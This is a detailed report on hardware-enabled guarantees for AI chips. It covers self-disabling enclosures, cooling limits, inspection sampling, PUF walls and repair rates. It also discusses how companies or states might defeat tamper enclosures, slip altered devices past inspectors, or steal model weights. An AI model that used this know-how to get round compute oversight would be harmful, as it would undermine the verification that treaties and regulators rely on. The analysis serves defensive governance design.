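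The design's main option uses one-time-programmable memory, whose bits a chip can set but not reset. The eFuses in Petrie's earlier licensing design are one type. Burning an eFuse greatly increases its link's resistance. Antifuses, another type, start with high resistance and conduct after electrical stress, as Choe (2018) explains. The stress permanently breaks down a thin layer of oxide, according to Lipman and Humes's *A Flexible, Field-programmable ROM Replacement*.

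The interim report proposes scattering thousands or millions of antifuse bits through the accelerator. If the sensors detected tampering or the power failed, nearby capacitors would supply the energy to set the bits. Components such as the multiplication circuits would stop working once their bits were set. An attacker would then have to repair the chip in a huge number of places, and designers could make the repairs harder by placing the antifuses far from the surface.

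Ordinary chip factories could probably make such a system, but someone would still have to design the circuits. Petrie and colleagues do not estimate how much energy the capacitors would need or how much chip area the bits would occupy. They ask whether an automated focused ion beam could repair antifuses quickly. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues later used a focused ion beam to read data from a widely used kind of antifuse (*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*), contradicting manufacturers' claims about its security. An attacker who can read a bit may not be able to reset it, so a disabled accelerator might still be impossible to revive.

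The alternative is to destroy the chip with heat. Manufacturers could put nanothermite, a fine powder that burns extremely hot, in the package around the chip. This would not require changing the accelerator's circuits, so they could add it later in the design process. Burning the chip would also leave no doubt that it no longer worked and make its design harder to copy.

Experiments provide some support for this option. The add-on module in *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* destroyed a silicon chip of about 120 cubic millimetres in under ten milliseconds, and it can be added to any chip without a special chip design. A large accelerator die has roughly five times that volume. *AuPtCr microheater and nanoenergetic film based self-destruction microchip* reports that most other self-destruct mechanisms either suit only chips with special structures, which standard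 manufacturing processes can't accommodate, or work too slowly, with some taking years.

Petrie and colleagues warn that reactive material could complicate manufacturing and create safety problems if the design is poor. The memo's arrangement for power loss would add to the danger, because a dead battery in a warehouse could set off the material. A failed antifuse system would also destroy an expensive accelerator but would not start a fire.

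The interim report favours methods without significant new hazards, which points towards antifuses. But antifuses require the accelerator's designer to cooperate, probably years before the chips reach customers. Reactive material may therefore remain attractive to anyone who has to protect a chip whose design is already finished.

### Getting the heat out

The interim report mentions liquid cooling and airflow through metal foam as ways to remove the accelerator's heat, but it gives a calculation only for a solid copper wall that touches the chip and is cooled from outside.

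The calculation uses the standard formula for heat travelling in a straight line through a solid:

Δ*T* = *qL* / (*kA*)

Δ*T* is the temperature difference across the wall, *q* is the heat flow in watts, *L* is the wall's thickness, *k* is the thermal conductivity of the material and *A* is the area the heat passes through. For a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres and 2 centimetres of copper, this gives:

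Δ*T* = (700 × 0.02) / (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 42°C

If the outside of the wall were at 20°C, the chip would be at about 62°C. Petrie and colleagues used this example to show that an enclosure cooled this way would have to be thin as well as thermally conductive.

Accelerators now use much more power, but the temperature difference depends on how much heat each square millimetre produces. NVIDIA lists its Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400 watts, twice the figure in the example, but the chip has two large dies (pieces of silicon) instead of one. If each die is 820 square millimetres, the temperature difference is the same as in the example.

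The newer Rubin GPU is more demanding. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its power as 2,300 watts, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of its two dies at around 800 square millimetres. The same copper wall would then have a difference of:

Δ*T* = (2,300 × 0.02) / (401 × 0.0016) ≈ 72°C

With the outside at 20°C, the chip would reach 92°C. The outside would probably be warmer, because NVIDIA designs its Rubin racks for cooling liquid at 45°C. With the outside at that temperature, the chip would reach about 117°C, which is probably too hot for normal operation. A wall 2 millimetres thick would add only about 7°C, so copper itself need not be an obstacle.

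This one-dimensional model ignores the sideways spread of heat through the copper, which would lower the temperature in a real wall. It also somewhat overstates how concentrated the heat is, because the power figures cover the whole GPU, including its memory, while the area covers only the main dies. But the model assumes perfect contact between the chip and the copper and a fixed temperature at the outer surface, while in practice the joints and coolant would add thermal resistance and raise the temperature. It also ignores hot spots on the chip.

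The most important omission is probably the tamper sensor. A plain copper block cannot detect tampering, and the tamper-detecting meshes in existing enclosures are mostly plastic, which typically conducts heat about 2,000 times less well than copper. One-tenth of a millimetre of plastic directly over the chip would therefore impede heat as much as 20 centimetres of copper, and in the original example would add more than 400°C. Designers would have to spread the heat over a much larger area before it reached the mesh, make the mesh from a material that conducts heat better, or detect intrusion in some other way.

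### How the authors rated their design

Petrie and colleagues assessed the design against 18 objectives of their own. They thought most of the computing objectives, such as running general-purpose rules and accepting only authorised updates, looked achievable with existing technology, but they were less sure about the physical protection.

| Objective | What the authors thought achievable | What they left open |
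|---|---|---|
| Resisting physical tampering | Engineers can likely adapt existing enclosures to GPUs | How difficult a nation-state would find it to get past them |
| Cooling | Enclosures can likely handle the heat | Which design weakens security least |
| Manufacturing at scale within two to four years | Likely, with standard chip processes and existing enclosure techniques | The specific enclosure design |
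| Cost | A cheap processor is likely, and there is no major reason to expect expensive enclosures | The price of a particular design |
| False alarms | No estimate | How well engineers can calibrate the sensors |
| Preventing attackers from triggering the response at scale | No estimate | How to design sensors that resist this |
| Maintenance | Operators can replace faulty accelerators as they do now | How often the enclosures themselves would fail |
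| Fitting existing data centers | Little disruption if each enclosure fits inside current servers | Whether a suitable shape exists |

Several of the "likely" ratings rest on companies having made secure enclosures before, which is weaker evidence than it seems. By the time Immler and colleagues wrote, the type of mesh envelope they found in IBM's module was no longer available, and they warned that such specialised products often depend on a single supplier. The interim report's confidence about tampering relies on public literature, in which the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their successful attacks, so that literature is little evidence of what the attackers who matter most for a treaty can do.

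Malicious triggering may be the hardest open problem politically. A rival that found a way to set off many sensors at once could destroy a state's accelerators using the same mechanism that stops that state from breaking an agreement. A government would have reason to reject the enclosures unless it was confident that this could not happen.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG was technically feasible, but they did not know whether it could be secure enough without making accelerators too expensive or too slow. They also considered simpler versions, such as adding tamper-evident packaging to H100s and updating the firmware. Such packaging would probably not need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, though it would still depend on inspections.

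## The 2025 threat scenarios: when tamper evidence is enough

In April 2025 the flexHEG proposal became a series of three reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gave an overview, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discussed the proposal's use in treaties, and the third was the technical report by Petrie and Aarne. The main 2024 design had a single kind of enclosure, which disabled the accelerator if anyone tampered with it. In the 2025 series, the kind of enclosure depends on what the owner is promising and who might want to break the promise.

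### Promises about the past and the future

Petrie and Aarne accept a tamper-evident enclosure for claims about past use, such as a developer's claim that it has never trained a model with more than a certain amount of computation. The guarantee processor in each device can sign a statement to that effect, but someone who alters the hardware might be able to make it sign a false one. If inspectors find a breach, they know not to trust that device's statements, and the other parties can decide how to respond.

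Enforcing a developer's promise to stay below the limit next year requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator before the developer can get around the rules. With tamper evidence alone, the developer could keep its promise until it opened the enclosures, and the evidence would come too late to stop it from exceeding the limit.

The overview describes two corresponding kinds of treaty. In a verification-based agreement, states prove to each other that they are complying, but nothing physically stops them from cheating. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices themselves block prohibited work. Petrie and colleagues argue that a ruleset-based agreement could help where the threat of punishment fails, as with terrorists who don't care about it or states powerful enough to resist it. However, even a perfect self-disabling enclosure restricts only the accelerators inside it, so a state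 that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing accelerators without flexHEG.

Verification-based agreements depend on finding violations quickly. The overview summarises a game-theory model in which such an agreement could be stable under three conditions. States must detect cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race. They must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they must not think winning would be massively better than keeping the existing balance of power. These thresholds come from a very simplified model, but detection speed still matters for tamper evidence, which reveals cheating only at the next inspection.

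The overview also makes permanent disablement optional, whereas the 2024 memo required it. In the overview's design, tampering always erases the device's secret keys, so a breached device can no longer sign statements that others will believe.

### Four kinds of attacker

An appendix to the technical report describes four scenarios. CNAS had already classified settings by how hostile the chip's holder was, but Petrie and Aarne also consider what the attacker is trying to achieve, which largely determines how many devices it has to compromise. Their general rules imply an enclosure for each scenario, though they don't name one.

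In domestic oversight, the attacker is an AI company acting as a covert adversary. It may run its own data centers or use accelerators remotely through a cloud provider. A large prohibited training run would require many altered devices, but Petrie and Aarne expect the fear of whistleblowers to limit the plot to a few trusted employees. If regulators also carry out random inspections, the company must either tamper in a way that is hard to detect or alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost. Under these conditions, a tamper-evident enclosure should be enough.

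The company might prefer methods that avoid tampering with the enclosure. It could use a firmware flaw and deny that it did so deliberately, or exploit an ambiguity in the rules. Petrie and Aarne may also be relying too much on whistleblowers. The Volkswagen scheme, their own example of corporate cheating, involved dozens of employees.

When flexHEG is used to verify a treaty, the attacker is a state. The state is still a covert adversary, because verification has no purpose once a state openly stops complying. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the work and keep them quiet more easily than a company could. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on AI development would require many compromised chips, while a few might be enough to fine-tune or deploy a model in a prohibited way on a small scale. Random inspections and rival intelligence agencies provide the outside checks. Tamper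 evidence is again sufficient in principle, but it has to withstand much more skilled attackers.

A state might also help design or manufacture the enclosures and leave a weakness that only its own engineers know about. According to Aarne and Petrie, such weaknesses would be harder to find in physical defences than in software or processor designs, which reviewers can check more systematically. They suggest nesting enclosures from rival blocs, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Alternatively, each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. The second idea seems more practical for AI hardware, because nested enclosures would trap more heat.

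Treaty enforcement has to withstand an overt adversary as well as a covert one. A state that openly abandons its commitments could assign thousands of experts to attack the devices. One software flaw might unlock the whole fleet, while escaping a licensing scheme by physical attack could require altering thousands or millions of accelerators one by one. Intelligence agencies might give some warning, but inspections help little once the state has expelled the inspectors. The enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator by itself.

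That ability creates a risk of sabotage, which Petrie and Aarne compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The overview proposes keeping the tamper sensors and the disabling mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor. This should prevent anyone from triggering them over the network, but someone nearby could still set off the sensors deliberately.

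The last scenario is the theft of model weights or other secrets. Here the owner of the accelerators wants the protection, and the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee. The attacker may need to compromise only one device, perhaps in a data center where the developer runs its finished models. No treaty brings in inspectors, so the checks outside the device are mainly the owner's security measures.

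This scenario calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure that deletes all keys and confidential data as soon as it detects an intrusion. The enclosure doesn't have to destroy the accelerator, but the owner needs to know about the intrusion so that nobody puts a compromised device back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that the owner investigate any device that misses one.

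### The return of inspections

Three of these scenarios involve rules that bind the accelerator's owner, and in all three Petrie and Aarne rely partly on outside checks. The flexHEG memo had presented the technology as a replacement for human inspections, but the interim report by Petrie and colleagues, published the same month, suggested random inspections to supplement tamper-responsive enclosures. The 2025 overview called occasional inspections "likely a practical necessity" for early versions.

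According to the overview, the original idea came from David Dalrymple, who works at the agency that commissioned the series. He envisioned devices that would enforce agreed rules automatically, with no software bugs and no possibility of physical tampering, so governments would not need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues changed the approach because they concluded that nobody could justifiably trust a new technology that much before it had been widely used.

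Inspections reduce privacy because inspectors need a registry of the devices and their owners. Aarne and Petrie say states could do without a registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and if nobody was worried about misuse of ordinary chips. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on flexHEG.

Other proposals also combine hardware with inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers devices that monitor AI chips from outside. Tamper-evident enclosures would protect these devices, and inspectors would regularly check a random sample. The paper describes tamper-proofing as an ideal addition. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concludes that reasonable assurance would probably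 need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors often arrive at short notice, so that the data center's operator has no time to hide anything. The operator may worry that the inspectors are spies. In nuclear arms control, according to the paper, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors at all times.

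### How many devices to inspect

Suppose a state has *N* enclosed accelerators and has altered *m* of them. Inspectors choose *n* at random and, for the moment, always recognise an altered device. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *m*/*N* of landing on an unaltered device, so the chance of catching at least one altered device is about:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*

This is essentially Shavit's inspection formula, with altered devices in place of chips that recorded an illegal training run. It assumes that inspectors choose each device independently, which is accurate enough when they check only a small share of the devices.

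The table applies the formula to a stock of 100,000 accelerators. The first two rows use the sizes of real training clusters. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Altered devices | Possible purpose | Chance of catching at least one in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
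|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | A training run on the scale of Llama 3 | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 2,048 | A training run on the scale of DeepSeek V3 | 99.8% | 112 |
| 100 | Prohibited fine-tuning or deployment on a small scale | 26% | About 2,300 |
| 1 | Stealing a model's weights | 0.3% | 90,000 |

The last figure comes from the exact calculation, because the approximation fails when inspectors check most of the stock. If only one device is altered, the chance of finding it is *n*/*N*, so a 90% chance requires inspecting 90% of the accelerators.

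Random inspections therefore work well against the mass tampering that a large training run requires. The chance of detection depends mainly on *mn*/*N*, the average number of altered devices in the sample. When that number is three, inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device.

Repeated inspections also help detect smaller violations. If inspectors check a new random sample of 300 devices each month, they have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered devices within a year. If only one device has been altered, the chance is about 3.5%.

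But even if tampering were certain to be detected, the model's weights would not be protected. A state that discovers a secret training run may be able to stop it or retaliate before the cheater gains much. Once a thief has copied the weights, however, finding the broken enclosure does not recover them. Protecting secrets therefore requires a device that erases its keys during the attack.

Aarne and Petrie use the same reasoning for factories. If testers examine one in every thousand finished devices, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie would add other checks, such as sending devices to randomly chosen testing facilities and customers.

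The formula assumes that altered devices are among those the inspectors can choose. A state could try to keep them out of the sample by reporting them as broken. Failures are common enough to make this plausible. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices could also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps.

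Several companies might also each contribute a few altered devices to one secret training run. An inspector checking only one company would then be searching for far fewer of them. Shavit recognised this problem in the earlier logging scheme and suggested monitoring all owners as if they were one, although that takes many more inspections.

### If states can defeat the best enclosures

The 2024 interim report said it was unclear whether state attackers could compromise the best secure enclosures. In the 2025 technical report, Petrie and Aarne wrote that such attackers "can likely compromise" the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

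Petrie and Aarne don't attribute this change to a newly broken product. They say that nobody has publicly broken the top-rated devices then on sale from IBM and Private Machines, and that little public information exists about how those devices resist tampering. Even so, the new judgement is more sensible than the old one, because states publish so little about their attacks. It leaves a large gap between the proposal and existing products, because the overview still calls for enclosures that can resist highly motivated states.

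The main risk to tamper evidence is that a state could get in without leaving a sign. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that attackers can defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of the accelerators in a data center without anyone noticing. They suggest combining several kinds of protection. Cameras are a useful addition because they can record tampering that leaves no mark on the device.

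The sampling formula shows how much depends on this. If inspectors recognise an altered device with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − *dm*/*N*)^*n*

With 2,048 altered devices and 300 inspections, reducing *d* from 100% to 10% lowers the chance of detection from 99.8% to 46%. Inspectors would then need about 1,120 inspections for a 90% chance of detection.

The real risk could be higher, because the formula assumes that each missed sign of tampering is independent of the others. If a state has found a method that leaves nothing for inspectors to see, they will miss it every time, and more inspections of the same kind won't help. A few thorough laboratory examinations may therefore be more useful than thousands of quick looks at a seal.

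For treaty enforcement, the cost of defeating each device's enclosure matters most. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so a stock of 100,000 would be worth $3 billion. If a state could open each enclosure and keep the accelerator working for $1,000, it could free the whole stock for $100 million. At $100,000 per device, the cost would be $10 billion, and the state would probably do better to look for unrestricted chips elsewhere. Without a rough estimate of this cost, it is hard to know whether self-disabling enclosures could hold a state to a treaty. A high cost per device protects model weights much less, because a thief may have to pay it only once.

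Petrie and Aarne's standard is that cheating should not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, and say that surprise inspections made secret violations less worthwhile. The precedent is discouraging because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

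If states don't trust the monitoring of their rivals' chips, their other options have serious drawbacks. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests they might let each other see everything their AI chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefits of the AI models they already have.

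## The 2025 enclosure options: size, cooling and repair

The 2024 design gave each accelerator its own enclosure. In their 2025 technical report, Petrie and Aarne reconsidered that decision and weighed options ranging from enclosing a single chip to enclosing an entire data center.

### Where to put the wall

Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they depend less on the details of a particular accelerator. Matching the dimensions of a standard tray or rack would help further, and the NVL72 already uses an open rack standard. An enclosure around a single chip would need the chip designer's help, but it could be in place early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam to get through it. Petrie and Aarne would still consider adding a larger enclosure around it, to make it harder to bring such equipment near the chip.

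The table applies this reasoning to the NVL72.

| Boundary | Ease of deployment | Surface to protect | Accelerators gained per breach | Access for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Hardest, because the chip designer has to build it in | Smallest | 1 | Operators replace the sealed chip |
| Board | Needs a design for each type of board | Small, but fast links cross it | 2 | Operators replace the board |
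| Tray | Easier if it fits a standard tray | Roughly a square metre | 4 | Operators replace the tray |
| Rack | Easier again, with standard dimensions | Several square metres | 72 | Someone opens the rack, or it runs on spare parts |
| Data center | Easiest, because the building already exists | A whole building | All of them | Staff work inside the boundary |

A larger surface leaves more room for flaws, and the best-studied tamper-detecting walls are small. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope of 18.5 by 9 centimetres. The server case in which Staat and colleagues tested their radio sensor has about 54 times that area.

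Larger enclosures also let an attacker who wants thousands of accelerators get them with fewer breaches. This greatly weakens a scheme that relies on the cost of each breach. It does little harm to one that relies on random inspections, which would work about equally well at any size because the share of altered enclosures stays roughly the same.

Enclosing a whole rack keeps the NVLink connections between its 72 GPUs inside the wall. If the enclosure covered only a tray or board, this very fast traffic would cross the wall and need encryption. Petrie and colleagues also allow one guarantee processor to manage several accelerators in a shared enclosure. This would require fewer parts, but a failed processor could stop every accelerator it manages.

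A data center is an enclosure only in a loose sense. Technicians work inside it every day, so inspecting its outer wall cannot reveal whether one of them altered a server. Cameras and guards would have to provide most of the protection against tampering.

### Four ways to remove the heat

The GPUs in an NVL72 rack give off up to 1,200 watts each, which adds up to nearly 5 kilowatts per tray and about 86 kilowatts per rack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast connections between chips as outstanding challenges for enclosures, because both have to cross the enclosure's boundary. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to handle the heat.

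The enclosure wall could be a thin layer between the chip and its cooler. This design needs no openings for air or liquid, and the cooler stays outside, where technicians can reach it. But the plastic in existing tamper-detecting meshes would trap too much heat for a large accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne do not name a material that could both detect tampering and conduct enough heat. Removing the cooler for repair might also damage the layer beneath it.

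In the other three designs, the enclosure contains the cooler as well as the chip. An air-cooled enclosure needs holes, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metallised foam. Air would flow through winding passages in the foam that leave no line of sight to the electronics, and a radio sensor would check that the foam's shape had not changed.

The radio sensor may be least sensitive where the foam is. Staat and colleagues cite research suggesting that regions within a quarter of a wavelength of an enclosure's walls may be insensitive. At the wavelengths they used, that is roughly 1 to 3.5 centimetres. In their tests, the signal changed noticeably only once a needle was about 10 millimetres in. A thicker foam plug or extra antennas might help, but thicker foam would also restrict the airflow. Commercial security equipment offers only a modest precedent. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*,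 baffles in the vents of one network appliance prevent probing from outside, but the appliance's physical protections overall are meant to deter casual intruders.

Air cooling also takes up space. Petrie and Aarne note that air-cooled trays are taller than trays in which liquid carries heat directly from the chips, and the NVL72 needs liquid cooling to fit so many GPUs into a rack.

The simplest way to liquid-cool an enclosure is to run the coolant pipes through its wall, so that existing data center plumbing could supply it. Each pipe needs a gap in the tamper-detecting wall, and the joint around it has to survive vibration and repeated heating. An intruder who came through the pipe would have to break out of it to reach the electronics, which would probably cause a leak. Petrie and Aarne suggest a defensive layer that lets liquid through, but it could clog or slow the flow. The owner would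 control the coolant's temperature, so the enclosure would need its own sensors to detect deliberate chilling or overheating.

The last option keeps one loop of coolant permanently inside the enclosure. A heat exchanger at the wall passes the heat to a second loop outside. The two liquids never mix, so no pipe leads from the outside to the chips. The exchanger can be much larger than a chip, which makes it easier to move heat through a solid barrier. However, the barrier inside the exchanger becomes part of the security boundary and needs some way to detect damage. The exchanger also adds thermal resistance, and the inner loop needs a pump that nobody can replace without opening the enclosure.

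The closed loop looks like the best choice for a rack, which has room for a spare pump. Pipes through the wall seem more practical for a tray. Either design would need extensive testing around the openings in the wall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that adapting existing enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work.

### Walls that act as a key

A wall that acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery, because the device checks the wall at each startup instead of monitoring it continuously.

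Garb and colleagues describe an envelope with two layers of 16 copper electrodes, which overlap at 256 places. The device compares the capacitances at these places in pairs and derives a key from the 128 measurements. It uses this key to decrypt its other secrets and never has to store the key while the power is off. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide would destroy two electrodes and change the result.

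An intruder can take as long as they like with an unplugged device, but the damage will still be there when it restarts. There is also no monitoring circuit to raise false alarms during shipping. Immler and colleagues made their physical unclonable function (PUF) covers with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology, which many companies can supply. They tested 115 covers and aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the best battery-powered modules.

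Heat makes the key harder to reproduce. When Garb and colleagues analysed covers between −20 and 60°C, some measurements moved by more than ten times the normal noise. Error correction can compensate for this, but it might also correct the changes caused by a drilled hole and return the right key to a damaged device. They propose a code, tested in simulation, that corrects normal drift but leaves an attacker about 100 bits short of the key, with about 2^100 possibilities to try. An accelerator could heat the wall above 60°C, particularly if it restarts right after a long training run, so a PUF for AI hardware would need tests at higher temperatures.

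PUFs are also slow to respond. Measuring the whole mesh takes about 50 milliseconds, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds. Some attacks on a running device require a response within milliseconds, so the covers made by Immler and colleagues also check for broken or short-circuited tracks while the device is on. The key is also exposed during use, because it passes through ordinary wires and registers that laboratory equipment might be able to read. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those parts without first destroying the PUF.

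A more serious limit is that an accelerator may still run after it loses its key. Petrie and Aarne suggest preventing this by encrypting the chip's firmware or its finely tuned settings, so that the chip needs the key to run. But the firmware would probably be the same on every chip of a given model, so an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on all of them. Encrypting settings unique to each chip would be better, unless the attacker learned how to calculate them.

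PUF walls therefore suit treaty verification much better than enforcement against a state that has openly left a treaty.

### How often something breaks

Meta's Llama 3 run offers a way to estimate how often an enclosure would need repair. Of its 466 interruptions in 54 days, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classes 47 as planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the other 419, or roughly 327. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives the exact number of GPUs as 16,384. The yearly rate of hardware interruptions per GPU is then:

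λ = (327 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.135

If interruptions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance that an enclosure with *n* GPUs has at least one in a year is:

1 − exp(−λ*n*)

This gives about a 13% chance of at least one hardware interruption in a year for one GPU, 42% for a tray of four and 99.99% for a rack of 72. The rack would average almost ten interruptions a year.

Newer data are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78% of them. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 0.08 hardware interruptions per GPU per year. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes, which implies about 0.23 hardware failures per GPU per year if the hardware share is the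 same. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

Many faults that interrupt training, however, can be fixed without opening a server. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times during the Llama 3 run, because software handled the other interruptions. More than three machines may have needed repair, since the software may have set broken servers aside for a technician to fix later. In the newer job, kernel faults and system hangs were usually temporary, and restarting the server cleared them. A firmware bug caused a growing number of the storage failures. One faulty machine can also interrupt training repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

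Many of the faulty parts would also be outside a small enclosure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 419 unexpected interruptions, of which GPUs and their memory caused 268 (64%) and network switches and cables caused 35. (The paper's text gives 58.7% for GPUs and their memory, apparently because its percentage for faulty GPUs does not match its count.) A technician could replace the switches and cables without opening an enclosure that held only the accelerator, whereas a sealed rack would contain many of them.

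The table includes a more generous case in which only one hardware interruption in ten requires someone to open the enclosure.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly rate per GPU | 1 GPU | 4 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, all hardware interruptions | 0.135 | 13% | 42% | 99.99% |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, hardware only | 0.082 | 8% | 28% | 99.7% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, hardware only | 0.228 | 20% | 60% | Almost 100% |
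| Llama 3, if one in ten requires opening | 0.0135 | 1.3% | 5% | 62% |

One in ten may be too optimistic. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers with eight GPUs, they amount to 0.03–0.075 failures per GPU per year. If half of those failures needed the vendor, the repair rate would range from slightly above the rate in the table's last row to almost three times that rate.

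New hardware may fail more often. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on accelerators early in their life and the several steps needed to return each affected server to service. Manufacturers could reduce this problem by running new accelerators for some time before sealing them in, though that would delay delivery.

### Running on spares

An enclosure could stay closed longer if it contained more accelerators than its owner needed. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which have spare regions of memory to replace worn-out ones. Spare accelerators would be easier to use in the NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's grids of TPU accelerators, where network traffic has to go around a failed chip.

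Cloud operators and AI developers already keep spares, but they can normally repair what breaks. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and the team swapped in a spare server each time. That is about 0.11 problems per GPU per year, close to the Llama 3 rate. Even this reserve, which added 7% to the number of servers, would not have lasted long without repairs if most of the failures were permanent.

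*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. If each GPU were available 99.9% of the time, the systems would need a quarter as much extra capacity.

A permanently sealed rack would need enough spare accelerators for its whole life. If each accelerator runs for four years and one hardware interruption in ten disables it permanently, about 5% would fail, and the owner would have to start with about 6% more than were needed at the end. If one interruption in four were permanent, the owner would have to start with 14% more. Some of this is not an additional cost, because owners have to replace failed accelerators anyway. But they would have to buy the replacements in advance and could not repair the ones that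 failed.

Spare GPUs don't help if a switch, power supply or coolant pump fails. A sealed rack would also need spares for these, and software that could work around failed parts. Such software is improving. Salpekar and colleagues built a system in which groups of several thousand GPUs train copies of the same model. If one GPU fails, only its group stops and restarts. They found that this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80% at a scale of about 100,000 GPUs.

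### Supervised repairs and false alarms

The alternative is to let technicians open the enclosure while someone watches. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap includes access rules that would stop people from disguising tampering as maintenance. This is a sensible priority because banks found that maintenance engineers were the hardest attackers to keep out of their early security modules.

Designers can make maintenance easier by keeping routinely serviced parts outside the tamper-protected boundary. Thales' *System Behavior with Hardware Tamper Events* describes a security appliance on which anyone can remove the air filter without setting off an alarm, but opening the fan compartment behind it counts as tampering. A designer could likewise put network cards, power supplies and external pumps outside the boundary.

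A conductive mesh cannot be opened for repair and sealed again, but the radio system made by Staat and colleagues can record a new reference signal after a repair, which makes it better suited to a tray or rack. The supervisors would have to control that step, because if the owner could record the new reference alone, the sensor would accept any changes the owner had made.

For a stock of 100,000 accelerators, the one-in-ten assumption gives about 1,350 openings a year, or nearly four a day. If each opening took two supervisors half a day, six or seven full-time supervisors could do the work. Their wages would be tiny compared with the accelerators' $3 billion value. It would be harder to persuade a state to let its rivals' representatives into its most important data centers almost every day.

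Spares would make the visits more predictable. Under the same assumption, a rack of 72 would lose one accelerator a year on average. With three spares, about 98% of racks could run for a year without running short of accelerators, and supervisors could open each rack on an agreed date. Combining spares with scheduled visits seems more realistic than never opening the rack. This wouldn't work if a state expelled the supervisors, but the state would then also lose access to authorised repairs.

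False alarms would create more work, or destroy hardware if the enclosure responded by disabling it. In Staat and colleagues' server test, ignoring the 30% of frequencies that varied most made tampering easier to recognise, but normal and suspicious readings still sometimes overlapped.

If every enclosure has the same chance of a false alarm, the average number of accelerators lost doesn't depend on how many share an enclosure. Rack enclosures would have fewer false alarms in total than enclosures for single accelerators, but each would disable 72 accelerators. A rack's larger surface and extra sensors would probably give it a higher false alarm rate than a small enclosure. That favours small enclosures for any design that permanently disables the chip.

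A reversible response would be much less costly. Thales' security modules lock after a tamper alarm until an authorised person clears the alarm or someone resets the device. An enclosure used for verification could similarly erase its keys and wait for inspectors to check it and issue new ones. For treaty enforcement, however, the lock would have to withstand a state that could take as long as it needed to break it, which is the problem permanent disablement is supposed to solve.

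### How much extra cost is acceptable

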